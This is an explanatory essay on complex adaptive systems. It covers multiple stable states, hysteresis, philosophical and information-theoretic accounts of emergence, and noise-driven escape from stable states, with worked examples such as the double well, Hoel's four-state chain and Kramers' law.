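# Emergence, multiple stable states and the limits of control in complex adaptive systems

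## The basic concepts of complex adaptive systems, stable states and transitions

A complex adaptive system is a system of many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Economies, ecosystems, cities and the immune system are standard examples. Researchers began to study these systems as a single subject in the 1980s, many of them at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre founded in New Mexico in 1984. They used tools from physics, biology, economics and computer science.

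Under the same external conditions, a complex adaptive system may be able to settle into any of several states, and it can move abruptly from one to another. This matters especially to anyone who has to manage such a system. Whether a designer can choose its final state depends on what keeps the system in a state and what can move it out. The terms for both are fairly exact and come mostly from physics.

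### What adaptation adds

In the term "complex adaptive system", "complex" is less precisely defined than "adaptive". Newman (2011) acknowledges in *Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, that it has no precise technical definition. Most researchers would accept a system of many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is more than the sum of what the parts do. A magnet fits this definition, and Newman includes both magnets and crystals. But a magnet does not adapt, because the rules its atoms follow never change. Newman treats adaptation as a further property that many, but not all, complex systems have.

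In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) defines these systems as large numbers of components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. Holland, a computer scientist who originated genetic algorithms (programs that evolve good solutions from competing ones), lists four features. The agents act simultaneously and exchange signals. Each agent's actions depend on the signals it receives. Their rules combine into reusable modules, so an agent can respond to a new situation by combining rules it already has. The agents also change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance. This last feature is the most demanding because an agent has to work out which earlier actions led to a much later success, as a chess player must after a long game, and then find new rules that are better than random guesses.

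The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, a co-founder of the Santa Fe Institute, described complex adaptive systems in terms of how they use information. In an October 1997 interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, he said that such a system takes in a stream of data about itself and the world, compresses the regularities into a short "schema", and uses the schema to describe, predict or act. The results then favour some schemata over others, so the schemata evolve. The schema is the genotype in biological evolution and a theory in science. The system does not have to be alive, and Gell-Mann counted neural networks on a computer as examples.

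These definitions differ somewhat. Gell-Mann remarked that what he called a complex adaptive system is what Holland would call a single adaptive agent. His chapter *Complex Adaptive Systems* (1994) acknowledges that groups at the institute had different points of view and vocabularies. The glossary entry *complex adaptive system* on Complexity Explorer, the institute's teaching site, defines the term broadly enough to fit all these views, as a complex, nonlinear, interactive system that can adapt to a changing environment. In *What is complex systems science?*, Krakauer describes the institute's whole subject as the adaptive world from cells to societies, which seems to exclude Newman's magnets. It can also be unclear what adapts. An undated introduction with the same title as Newman's survey, *Complex Systems*, uses the neural network as its example, and there one might say that the network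 adapts but its individual units do not.

*Introduction to Multi-Agent Simulation* (2008) notes that the direct impact of an outside change on an adaptive system is only part of its effect, because the system then responds. A controller therefore has to consider more than the immediate result. For example, the number of bacteria an antibiotic kills during an afternoon in the laboratory is a poor guide to how well the drug will work after the bacteria have evolved under it for ten years.

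### A ball in a double well

The vocabulary of stable states is easiest to learn on something that does not adapt at all: a ball on a track with two hollows. Let x be the ball's position and let its height be

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx,

where h tilts the track. The ball moves as if through thick syrup. It has no momentum, and its speed at any point is just the downhill slope there: dx/dt = −dV/dx = x − x³ + h. Frey and Brauns (2020), in *Self-organisation of Protein Patterns*, a set of lecture notes, analyse a slightly more general version and point out that V has the same form as a standard approximation to the energy of a magnet in an outside field.

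In the magnet, x stands for the average direction of an enormous number of atomic magnets. It is a coarse-grained variable because it replaces their individual directions with one number, and an order parameter because its value shows which state the whole magnet is in. The tilt h corresponds to the outside field. It is a control parameter, a quantity that is set from outside and can change which states are stable. V is the energy landscape.

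When the track is level (h = 0), the slope is zero where x³ = x, at x = −1, 0 and +1. The height is −1/4 at the two outer points and 0 in the middle, so −1 and +1 are the bottoms of hollows and x = 0 is the top of the hill between them. A ball at either bottom rolls back after a small push, so both are stable states. A ball on the hilltop could in principle stay there, but the slightest disturbance sends it off to one side. Every starting point left of zero leads to −1, and every starting point right of zero leads to +1. These two stretches of track are the basins of attraction. To cross from one stable state to the other, the ball has to climb a barrier of height 1/4.

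Real systems are also subject to fluctuations, which act like small random kicks to the ball. The ball mostly jiggles about the bottom of its hollow, but once in a while a run of kicks in the same direction carries it over the hill. The system can therefore change state without any change in outside conditions. How long this takes depends on the height of the hill and the strength of the kicks.

Now put the ball in the left hollow and slowly raise h.

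| Tilt h | Left stable state | Right stable state | Climb out of the left | Climb out of the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | +1.09 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.385 | disappears at −0.58 | +1.15 | 0 | 0.75 |

At h = 0.2 the ball has shifted by only 0.12, so an observer watching only its position would notice little change, but the barrier has lost two thirds of its height. The left hollow disappears when its bottom meets the hilltop, which requires the slope and curvature of V to be zero at the same point. Zero curvature means 3x² = 1, so x = −1/√3, and putting this into the slope equation gives h = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Mathematicians call this meeting a saddle-node bifurcation. Once h exceeds this value, the ball can no longer rest on the left and rolls to about +1.15.

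Suppose the controller tries to undo this by turning h back to 0.38. The left hollow exists again, but the ball stays in the right one. At h = 0 it sits at +1. It returns to the left only when h falls to about −0.385, where the right hollow disappears. This need to take conditions well past the point where a change happened in order to undo it is called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, the ball's position depends on its history as well as on the value of h.

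Researchers also use this picture for systems other than magnets. *Mean-field theory for double-well systems on degree-heterogeneous networks* (2022) describes an element with two such thresholds and notes that similar models represent ecosystems, ocean circulation and ice sheets. It then links many of these double-well elements in a network to study how one jump sets off others. In observed data, a sudden jump is weak evidence for two stable states, because a system with only one will also jump if its surroundings change suddenly. Hysteresis is better evidence, as is observing both states under the same conditions.

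### First-order, continuous and phase-like transitions

Physicists divide phase transitions into two kinds. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous transition it changes without a jump. Iron, for example, loses its magnetisation gradually as it warms, and loses the last of it at a definite temperature, around 770 °C.

The double well can show both abrupt and smooth transitions. Frey and Brauns replace the term −x²/2 with −rx²/2, so that r sets how pronounced the two hollows are. With r fixed at 1, a sweep of h makes the ball jump. With h fixed at 0, slowly raising r from negative to positive values splits the single hollow at x = 0 into two, at −√r and +√r, which move apart smoothly. If r goes back down, the ball retraces its path. The ball jumps at thresholds of h = ±2(r/3)^(3/2), which move closer together quickly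 as r shrinks, from about ±0.385 at r = 1 to ±0.048 at r = 1/4. At r = 0 the hysteresis is gone. A controller that can change both r and h can therefore move the ball from left to right without a jump, by lowering r below zero, changing h, and raising r again.

Continuous thresholds also occur in populations. Frey and Brauns describe an infection in a well-mixed population of size n, with infection rate λ and recovery rate δ. If n is below δ/λ, the infection dies out. If n is larger, the number of sick people settles at n − δ/λ, which rises from zero without a jump as n increases.

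The ball simplifies first-order transitions because, without fluctuations, it stays in its hollow until that hollow disappears. A large physical system with enough time settles in the deeper hollow, so its transition comes at h = 0, where the two are equally deep. Real materials change state somewhere between these two points, which is why clean water can remain liquid well below its freezing point.

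Strictly speaking, a phase transition is a point at which the free energy of a substance (the quantity it minimises at a fixed temperature) or one of its derivatives jumps or diverges. This happens only in the limit of infinitely many parts. With finitely many parts and ordinary interactions, the free energy is a smooth function of temperature at any temperature above zero. A glass of water has so many molecules that nobody could detect the difference from the infinite limit, but in a fish population or a group of thirty people, the change spreads over a range of conditions and varies from one run to the next.

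Many systems also don't fit the definition because energy or material constantly flows through them, whereas free energy in the textbook sense is defined for systems at thermal equilibrium. The proteins that Frey and Brauns study consume chemical fuel to maintain their patterns, so the patterns are steady but not at equilibrium.

Learning causes a deeper difficulty because the parts that produce the landscape change as the system moves through it, so a second sweep of h may meet a different track. Holland goes further, arguing that agents who keep revising their rules rarely reach equilibrium, that steady states are short-lived at best, and that the mathematics of attractors (another name for stable states) is of limited help. If he is right about most adaptive systems, the double well is a poor guide to them. However, he argues from the structure of the agents' rules rather than from measurements,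 and according to a lecture on Complexity Explorer, a system of adapting agents can end up in an equilibrium. If the ball settles in a day and the track takes years to change shape, a stable state describes the system well for most of those years, but the concept stops being useful when both change at the same pace.

For these reasons, "phase-like transition" is the safer term for an abrupt change in the whole state of a finite, driven or learning system.

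### Systems with no energy function

The picture of the ball has another limit, which would apply even if nothing in the system learned. When a single variable describes a system, a landscape always exists, and it is the integral of the rate of change with the sign flipped. With two or more variables, a landscape exists only if their effects on each other are symmetric, meaning that a small change in x has the same effect on the rate of change of y as an equal change in y has on the rate of change of x. Foxes and rabbits don't meet this condition, because more rabbits lead to more foxes, while more foxes lead to fewer rabbits.

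A landscape in which a system's state always rolls downhill, like a ball, can't describe a cycle, because the ball would have to be lower when it returned to a point than when it left. Frey and Brauns give the example of the Brusselator, a model chemical reaction whose two concentrations circle endlessly around an unstable resting point. Living cells have similar cycles. In the bacterium *E. coli*, proteins of the Min family travel from one end of the cell to the other and back about once a minute, which helps the cell divide in the middle.

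A system can have stable states and basins even if it has no landscape, because it can return to a state after a small disturbance without running downhill on anything. The simple idea of a barrier no longer applies, but mathematicians have a substitute for the missing height, called the quasipotential. Reducing a system to one variable always produces a landscape, even if the full system has none, so a drawing of hills and hollows for public opinion, for example, proves very little.

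### Three aims of a controller

In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) reviews how wholes come to have properties that their parts lack, and observes that large interacting systems often have novel properties that nobody anticipated and that are hard to control. Failing to anticipate a property is a different problem from failing to control it, and a controller's aims need to be separated in the same way.

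One aim of control is to reach an intended state. With the ball at −1 and the target at +1, a controller can push it over the hilltop, or raise h past 0.385 and let the ball roll there. The controller can then stop pushing or return h to zero, and the ball rests at +1.

Holding the state is a different task. If the fluctuations are strong, the ball at +1 will eventually go back over the hill, so the controller may have to keep h at, for example, 0.2, where the climb out of the right hollow is nearly twice as high. The controller can even hold the ball on the hilltop, where no stable state exists, but only by watching it constantly and correcting every slip.

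The remaining aim is to know beforehand which state an action will produce. This is trivial when V is known. Without it, a controller who can measure h only to within 0.02 cannot tell whether a rise to 0.38 will tip the ball, and one who has never explored the track beyond x = 2 does not know whether a hard push will leave the ball in a third hollow. Such a controller may still reach the target by trial and error, which works if mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but hysteresis makes some mistakes harmful and irreversible.

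Some medical interventions have succeeded without much foresight. Holland maintains that every carefully studied complex adaptive system has "lever points", where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect. He cites vaccines, which change an immune system for years, and adds that there is no theory for finding lever points.

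## How philosophers and scientists define and measure emergence

Holland's lever points would be easier to find if a few large-scale quantities captured how a whole system behaves. Researchers who study emergence ask whether such quantities exist and what they can do that the parts cannot. They have not agreed on a definition of emergence. McKenzie defines it by the novelty of the whole's properties. For example, graphite is soft and black, while diamond is hard and transparent. Both consist of carbon atoms, but no single carbon atom has any of these properties. Other writers have tied emergence to unpredictability, irreducibility or discontinuity, but McKenzie points out that nobody has established whether any of these is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

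His definition is broad, but it leaves open whether anyone could have deduced the property from the parts and whether changing the property would change anything else. These are the things a controller most wants to know.

### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the modern discussion of emergence its slogan in his 1972 article "More is Different". He accepted that simple fundamental laws govern everything, but denied that this lets anyone reconstruct the universe from those laws, because new properties appear at each level of size and complexity.

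Much of his argument concerned broken symmetry. The ball in the double well is an example. When the track is level, nothing in the ball's equation favours left or right, but it comes to rest on one side. Similarly, the laws that govern the atoms in a piece of iron favour no direction, yet cold iron can be magnetised in one. Fluctuations would keep reversing a magnet made of a handful of atoms, but a large magnet would take so long to reverse by itself that nobody will ever see it happen. Only the system's history determines which of the states allowed by the equations it is in.

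In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take "different" in Anderson's title to refer to the new variables and rules that scientists need once a symmetry has broken. For the iron, the new variable is the magnetisation, the order parameter of the previous section.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "weak emergence" for cases where reconstructing the whole from its parts would be too much work, and "strong emergence" for cases where it would be impossible even in principle.

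Mark Bedau's 1997 version of weak emergence covers properties that follow from a system's parts in such a complicated way that nobody can derive them except by simulating the system step by step. Traffic jams are a common example, and John Conway's Game of Life is a cleaner one. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, and the next state of each cell depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rules are trivial, but finding out what a crowded board will look like after a thousand steps generally requires running it for a thousand steps. In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Rosas, Mediano and colleagues find Bedau's formulation poorly suited to questions about how a whole relates to its parts, though they report that scientists usually accept it.

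David Chalmers, in "Strong and weak emergence" (2006), calls a property strongly emergent only if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts and their laws. He considers consciousness the only clear case. A strongly emergent property cannot change unless something in the parts changes, but it is supposed to have causal powers of its own. Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic", though he granted that it is logically possible.

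The philosopher Jaegwon Kim questioned whether mental states can cause anything if brain states fix them. Suppose that a person's fear causes a decision to run. One brain state fixes the fear and a later one fixes the decision, so the fear can cause the decision only by causing the later brain state. But by ordinary physical law, the earlier brain state is already enough to cause the later one. The fear therefore either does nothing or is a redundant second cause. Other philosophers have argued that the same reasoning applies to every property that depends on smaller parts, in which case temperature and inflation would also either do nothing or be redundant causes.

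A defender of strong emergence can deny that the earlier brain state is sufficient, but this means denying that physical causes account for all physical events. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) offers a reply that doesn't require this denial. When a thermostat reads 20 °C, for example, the exact arrangement of air particles in the room is enough to predict the reading, but it isn't necessary, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same one. The temperature is necessary, so if a cause should be necessary for its effect as well as sufficient, the temperature is a better candidate than the arrangement.

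Kim could answer that this makes temperature a better explanation without giving it any causal influence beyond that of the particles. The dispute matters little for control, because turning up the heating changes the particles and the temperature together, whichever counts as the cause. For the person adjusting the heating, it matters that the details temperature leaves out do not affect the reading.

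### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues build on this last point and define emergence, at a minimum, as the reorganisation of a system so that a new and often smaller description can predict its future without the microscopic details. A molecular description of water needs the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics predicts the flow from only a few bulk quantities.

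This almost reverses Bedau's definition. Krakauer and colleagues call a fluid emergent because there is a shortcut for predicting its behavior, which is what Bedau's crowded Game of Life board lacks. The same system can show both kinds of emergence. The glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who had only the rules would probably have to run them to discover gliders, but anyone who has seen one move can predict where it will be after 4,000 steps, as long as it hits nothing.

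Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and hold that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some are met. The first is scaling, in which adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with its own simple description. Criticality is a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description. Compression means that the system itself uses a condensed internal representation to work more accurately or efficiently. Novel bases are a small set of building blocks, a kind of alphabet, that the system finds and uses to encode regularities. Generalisation is the use of capabilities acquired in one task to solve different ones. For example, brains also process non-spatial information with groups of neurons that evolution organised into spatial maps.

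Only criticality involves an abrupt change, and Krakauer and colleagues state explicitly that emergence does not require one. An abrupt change is not enough for emergence either. A computer program that is useless until the programmer adds the final control loop improves suddenly at that point, but nothing has emerged. Krakauer and colleagues direct this point at researchers who call the abilities of language models emergent because they seem to appear suddenly as the models grow, a claim that is itself disputed.

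Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two origins of emergent order. In physics and chemistry, they describe "knowledge-out" emergence, where complex structure comes from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, although no one designed silicon and oxygen atoms to do that. Adaptive systems such as organisms, economies and brains show "knowledge-in" emergence, because much of their structure comes from a rich environment to which the parts have adjusted. Birds in a flock, for example, follow local rules of separation, alignment and cohesion that evolved.

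Knowledge-in emergence is harder to establish because adaptation adjusts each part individually and may have built the large-scale behaviour into the parts. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the system. One of their cases is OthelloGPT, a neural network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, which looks like compression. However, another study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose its moves.

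Two researchers might apply this account differently, because it requires only "at least some" of five conditions. Krakauer and colleagues also write that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it in, which makes the system's history part of the definition. But whether a compressed description predicts the system's future depends only on how the system works now. A trained network and an identical one produced by chance would respond to the same interventions.

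### Effective information

Some researchers have tried to replace such lists with a number. Hoel and two colleagues proposed in 2013 that emergence occurs when a coarse-grained description of a system has stronger causal relationships than the detailed one. They measured this strength with effective information. To calculate it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often, records the next state each time, and works out how much information the first state gives about the next. The result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

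Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives a small example with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to one of those three at random, with probability 1/3 each. State 4 always leads back to itself. If the experimenter starts the system in each state a quarter of the time, each state also follows a quarter of the time. The contribution of a starting state depends on how far the probabilities after it differ from this average:

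- After state 1, 2 or 3, each possible outcome has probability 1/3 instead of 1/4, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.
- After state 4, the single outcome has probability 1 instead of 1/4, which is worth log₂(4), or 2 bits.

The average over the four starting states is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or 0.81 bits.

States 1, 2 and 3 can be merged into a single state A, with the remaining state called B. Each state then always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets the system to A and B equally often, the choice fully determines the outcome, and the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than in the finer description, a gain Hoel calls causal emergence.

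A description with fewer states can have higher effective information because this measure is the product of size and effectiveness. Size is the logarithm of the number of states, and it falls from 2 bits to 1 when the four states are merged into two. Effectiveness measures how reliably each state leads to an outcome of its own, and it rises from 0.41 to 1. Hoel compares the merged description to an error-correcting code. Sending a message of twelve binary digits with the four states would take six steps and produce many errors, while sending it with A and B would take twelve steps and produce none.

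Most ways of merging states do not raise effective information. Pairing state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, for example, lowers the chain's effective information to 0.08 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, describes a similar case, a network in which one merging raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18.

Critics have concentrated on the rule that the experimenter must set every state equally often. Hoel names the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson among those who have objected to it. The four-state chain shows why the rule matters. Equal use of four states puts the system in the group of three 75% of the time, while equal use of A and B puts it there 50% of the time. The comparison therefore changes the experiment along with the description. If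 both descriptions get the same experiment, the advantage is gone:

| Share of trials starting in states 1–3 | Share starting in state 4 | Information, four states | Information, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's two figures come from opposite corners of this table. Rosas and colleagues also object that the equal weighting counts transitions that a system may never make in practice, and that the calculation requires the exact microscopic transition probabilities, which researchers seldom know.

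Hoel defends the equal weighting by comparing it with a randomised trial, in which experimenters override natural frequencies to isolate an effect. In his later paper, he adds that forcing the same weights on every level would have absurd results, because measuring how well a light switch controls a bulb would require weighting "on" and "off" by the atoms involved. This is a fair defence of using equal weights on the switch, but it doesn't show that the comparison between levels measures something in the system rather than in the choice of experiment.

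The later paper also revises the measure. Suppose that eight states form two groups of four, and that the system moves at random within whichever group it is in. Effective information is 1 bit both in full detail and after merging, so there is no emergence by the original measure, although the two groups are as clear as in the four-state chain. The revised measure leaves out size and uses effectiveness alone, which rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel reports that gains of this kind persist under other weightings, and they do in the four-state chain. With three quarters of the trials in the group of three at both levels, effectiveness is 0.41 before merging and 0.81 after. But the information is 0.81 bits in both cases, and the entire gain comes from dividing it by a maximum of 1 bit instead of 2. A critic could reasonably say that the coarser description scores higher only because it has fewer states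 to distinguish.

Neither version detects any emergence if the detailed level is perfectly deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state. Hoel considers it an open question whether fundamental physics is like that. Even if it is, he argues, the measure would help scientists choose a level of description when the lowest level is unknown, noisy or hard to model, as it is for anyone trying to manage a real system. On this defence, though, causal emergence may describe the model more than the world.

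### Synergy between the parts

Rosas and colleagues instead ask whether a large-scale feature predicts the future better than the parts do separately. Their basic concept is synergy, the information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) explain it with eyesight in *Greater than the parts*. A person who closes one eye still sees colour, so the two eyes provide that information redundantly. The depth information that comes from combining the two views is synergistic because it requires both eyes.

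The standard example in this theory uses parity, which here means whether the number of heads among three coins is even or odd. At each step the coins take a new random arrangement, but nine times out of ten it has the same parity as before. An observer who sees only one or two coins learns nothing about the next arrangement, but one who sees all three can predict its parity with 90% accuracy. The parity tends to persist even though watching the coins individually would reveal no influence between them. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling. If the parity instead determined how the first coin would fall next, they would call it downward causation, because a property of the whole would predict the behaviour of a part.

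The general definition by Rosas and colleagues has two requirements. A feature must be computable from the system's current state, possibly with some noise, so that it adds nothing for someone who already knows the full state. It must also contain information about the system's future that no single part contains. Stricter versions compare the feature with groups of parts up to a chosen size. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can have such features if and only if its parts are synergistic with respect to the future.

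Measuring synergy directly is impractical in large systems, so they also provide a simpler test. Let V be the feature, let X₁, X₂ and so on be the parts, and let I stand for the information that one quantity gives about another. Then

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + I(X₂ now; V later) + …].

If Ψ is greater than zero, V is causally emergent. In the coin example, the present parity gives 0.53 bits about the next parity and each coin gives none, so Ψ is 0.53. If Ψ is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for each part that has it. Three identical coins that never change would each give the same 1 bit about the majority, so Ψ would be 1 − 3 = −2. Those coins have no synergy, but in other systems the same overcounting can hide real synergy.

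Rosas and colleagues tried the test on three systems, including the Game of Life and a simulated flock of ten birds. In the Game of Life, they simulated collisions between gliders and other moving patterns on a 15-by-15 board for 1,000 steps. They used the types of pattern present as the feature and found a Ψ of 0.58 bits. The centre of the flock passed the test only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was moderate. Strong avoidance dispersed the flock and made its centre hard to predict. Without any avoidance, the centre was easy to predict, but so much of the information was available from individual birds that Ψ was negative.

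The third system was a macaque reaching with its arm while 64 electrodes recorded activity from its brain. A statistical model estimated the wrist's position from all the electrodes. The estimate passed the test with a Ψ of about 1.3 at an interval of 8 milliseconds. Rosas and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The result shows that the combined signal predicts more than the electrodes do one by one, which is a modest standard for a feature built from all 64.

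The result of any such test depends on what counts as a part. Two coins can be fully described by the face of each coin, or by the face of the first coin and the parity of the pair. In the second description parity is a part, so it is no longer synergistic. Mediano and colleagues consider this appropriate, since a theory about wholes and parts ought to give different answers for different parts. Their argument is convincing when the parts are birds, but less convincing when they are electrodes, because each electrode may pick up a mixture of sources in the brain.

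Researchers also disagree about whether the theory deals with causes at all. When it is applied to passive observations, it measures prediction. Hoel objects that such a measure depends on how varied the data are. In a ring of components that each copy their neighbour, every component fully determines the next, but if the ring always starts in the same state, the measured information is zero. Mediano and colleagues reply that their mathematics works equally well on data from interventions, and that the results then support causal conclusions under suitable conditions. However, researchers who intervene have to decide how often to set each state, which is the choice Hoel's critics object to.

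Rosas and colleagues suggest that their theory removes the apparent paradox in strong emergence, since a feature can depend on the parts at each instant and still have predictive power over time that no single part has. This doesn't answer Kim's objection, because a positive Ψ only shows that the feature predicts better than the parts taken one at a time. Kim's rival cause was the state of the whole brain, and the complete state of the parts always predicts at least as well as any feature computed from it.

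### What each account implies for control

For Krakauer and colleagues, coarse-grained descriptions are valuable because they provide levers for control and design. The four-state chain has such a lever, because a controller who puts the system anywhere in the group of three knows it will stay in that group and doesn't need to know which of the three states comes next. A and B are stable states, like those of the double well, and the merged description keeps the difference between them, which is the only one that lasts.

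A variable that predicts well may still be useless for control. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can prevent the storm by moving the needle. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for merging detailed states into coarse ones. The coarse description has to reproduce its own dynamics, and each coarse state has to be an adequate stand-in for the detailed states it summarises. If the second requirement fails, it matters how the controller brings the coarse state about. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) defines an intervention on a coarse state as giving equal probability to each detailed state within it. A government that raises average income can't intervene this way, because it raises the incomes of particular people, and the consequences may depend on which people they are.

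Synergistic features are also awkward to use for control because they are hard to measure accurately. Turning over any one of a hundred coins reverses their parity, but to set the parity to "even", a controller has to know the current parity, which means reading every coin. If each reading is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the controller will get the parity right only about 57% of the time. The same errors would hardly affect an estimate of an average, such as the proportion of heads. A high score for synergy therefore shows that a feature of the whole has predictive power, but not whether anyone could measure the feature well enough to use it.

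If strong emergence exists outside the mind, a designer could not predict a strongly emergent property from the parts, even with unlimited computing power. The designer would have to build the system and observe it. The property might still follow regular laws of its own, which people could learn by experiment and then use.

A controller can predict weakly emergent behaviour, but only by simulating it. Comparing ten possible actions in a system subject to chance, with a hundred random histories for each, takes a thousand runs of the model, and every run has to go through all the intermediate steps. The model also has to be accurate, which is reasonable to expect for the Game of Life but unlikely for an economy whose members are revising their own rules. Even unlimited simulation can't answer some questions about the long-run behaviour of such systems. A controller who can't run enough simulations,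 or doesn't trust the model, can instead make a small change, watch a coarse-grained variable and adjust. This requires a variable that responds clearly before the system has crossed a threshold, unlike the ball's position in the double well.

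## The mathematics of fluctuations and escape from a stable state

Mathematicians can calculate how long random fluctuations take, on average, to push a system out of a stable state, which path the system will probably follow, and whether its behaviour will change beforehand. Nobody can predict exactly when the system will leave. Controllers need these calculations whether they want to keep a system in its current state or move it to another.

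### Kramers' escape time

To include the kicks, the equation for the ball in the double well needs a second term:

dX = −V′(X) dt + √(2D) dW.

The first term is the downhill motion. In the second, dW is a new random number at every instant, with mean zero and variance dt, and D sets the strength of the noise. Physicists call this a Langevin equation.

To climb at speed v, the ball needs the noise to supply that speed and also to cancel the downhill pull, so the noise has to contribute v + V′. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, works out how unlikely this is from the bell curve. The probability that the kicks supply v + V′ for a short time dt is proportional to exp(−(v + V′)² dt/4D). Kicks at different moments are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. A whole climb therefore has a probability of roughly exp(−S/D), where

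S = ¼ ∫ (v + V′)² dt.

A fast climb takes very strong kicks, and a slow one takes a long run of them. To find the best compromise, write (v + V′)² as (v − V′)² + 4vV′. The integral of vV′ over time is the height gained, ΔV, so

S = ΔV + ¼ ∫ (v − V′)² dt.

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero when v = V′. The most likely climb is therefore the reverse of the ball's roll downhill, and its probability is about exp(−ΔV/D). If each attempt succeeds with this probability, the ball needs about exp(ΔV/D) attempts.

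Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives the remaining factor. In one dimension the average waiting time has an exact formula, a double integral in which almost everything comes from positions near the bottom of the hollow and the top of the hill. Treating V as a parabola at each of these points gives

T ≈ 2π / √(V″(bottom) × |V″(top)|) × exp(ΔV/D),

where V″ is the curvature and T is the average time the ball takes to reach the bottom of the other hollow. The physicist Hendrik Kramers published this result in 1940. He used a different method, which *Domain wall propagation and nucleation in a metastable two-level system* retraces. He imagined a steady supply of particles on one side of the barrier and a drain on the other, and divided the flow over the top by the number of particles in the well.

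On the level track, the curvature is 2 at the bottoms and −1 at the top, and the climb is 0.25, so T ≈ 4.44 exp(0.25/D). The average wait is about 660 units of time at D = 0.05 and about 98,000 at D = 0.025, so halving the noise makes the wait about 150 times longer.

The wait is just as sensitive to the barrier's height. If a controller tilts the track to h = 0.2 and the noise stays at D = 0.025, the formula gives an average wait of about 900 million units in the right hollow and about 150 in the left. A modest tilt can keep the ball on the right for practically any length of time, and some designers reshape barriers for this purpose.

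The waiting times vary widely around their average. When the noise is weak, they follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that the ball is still in place after s times the average wait is e⁻ˢ. About one ball in ten escapes within the first tenth of the average wait, and one in twenty is still there after three times the average. The process is also memoryless, so a ball that has sat in its hollow for 98,000 units is no more likely to leave in the next unit than one that has just arrived.

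Noise can have sources other than heat. In neural network training, it comes from the random choice of training examples. In a population of N interacting parts, it comes from the parts themselves, and Yan notes that its strength is then proportional to 1/N. For a magnet in which every atom influences every other equally, the barrier in the exponent therefore grows in proportion to N. If each atom contributes 0.1 to the exponent, the exponential factor is about 22,000 for 100 atoms and about 10⁴³ for 1,000, which is why Anderson's large magnet never reverses by itself.

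### Escape without an energy function

The argument about kicks never needed V to be an energy. In a system with several variables, let f be the velocity that the system would have without noise. The noise then has to supply the difference between the actual velocity and f, and the cost of a path is

S = ¼ ∫ |velocity − f|² dt.

This is the action that the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell introduced around 1970. Textbooks scale it differently, but with the factor ¼ it matches the height of the climb whenever an energy function exists. The quasipotential of a point is the smallest action of any path to it from the stable state, however long the path takes. The lowest quasipotential on the edge of the basin replaces ΔV, and the average escape time grows exponentially with the ratio of this value to D. As the noise weakens, the system almost always leaves near the point where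 this lowest value occurs.

In *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015), Nolting and Abbott used the quasipotential to compare two stable states in a model of plankton. The model tracks the densities of plant plankton and the animal plankton that eats it, and it has no energy function. On the quasipotential surface, the climb out of state A is about 0.007, while the climb out of state B, which has more of both kinds of plankton, is only about 0.001. A simulation with random disturbances spent 87% of its time in A's basin. Ecologists often judge stability by how quickly a system recovers from a small disturbance, and by that standard B is the more stable state, because disturbances die away at a rate of 0.093 there and 0.047 at A. The two measures can disagree because recovery speed depends on the curvature at the bottom of a hollow in the surface, which is a poor guide to the hollow's depth.

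The simulation supports the ranking but not the exact heights. Its noise corresponds to a D of 0.00125, which is larger than the climb out of B, and the theory applies only when D is much smaller than the climb.

With more than two stable states, even the heights of the barriers don't determine which state the system will occupy most, because that state has to be easy to reach as well as hard to leave. In Yan's example of three states on a circle, the third is the hardest to leave, but with weak noise the system spends nearly all its time in the second because it seldom reaches the third.

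When a system has many stable states, researchers can map the jumps between them. In *Patterns of patterns of synchronization*, Emenheiser, Chapman and colleagues (2016) simulated rings of oscillators that can settle into several synchronised patterns. Weak noise left the ring fluctuating around one pattern, and strong noise swamped the patterns. At intermediate levels, the ring stayed in one pattern for a time and then jumped to another. In the larger rings, the time taken to leave a pattern was exponentially distributed. The researchers represented a ring of eleven oscillators as a network whose nodes are the patterns and whose links are the observed jumps.

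### Why the way back can differ

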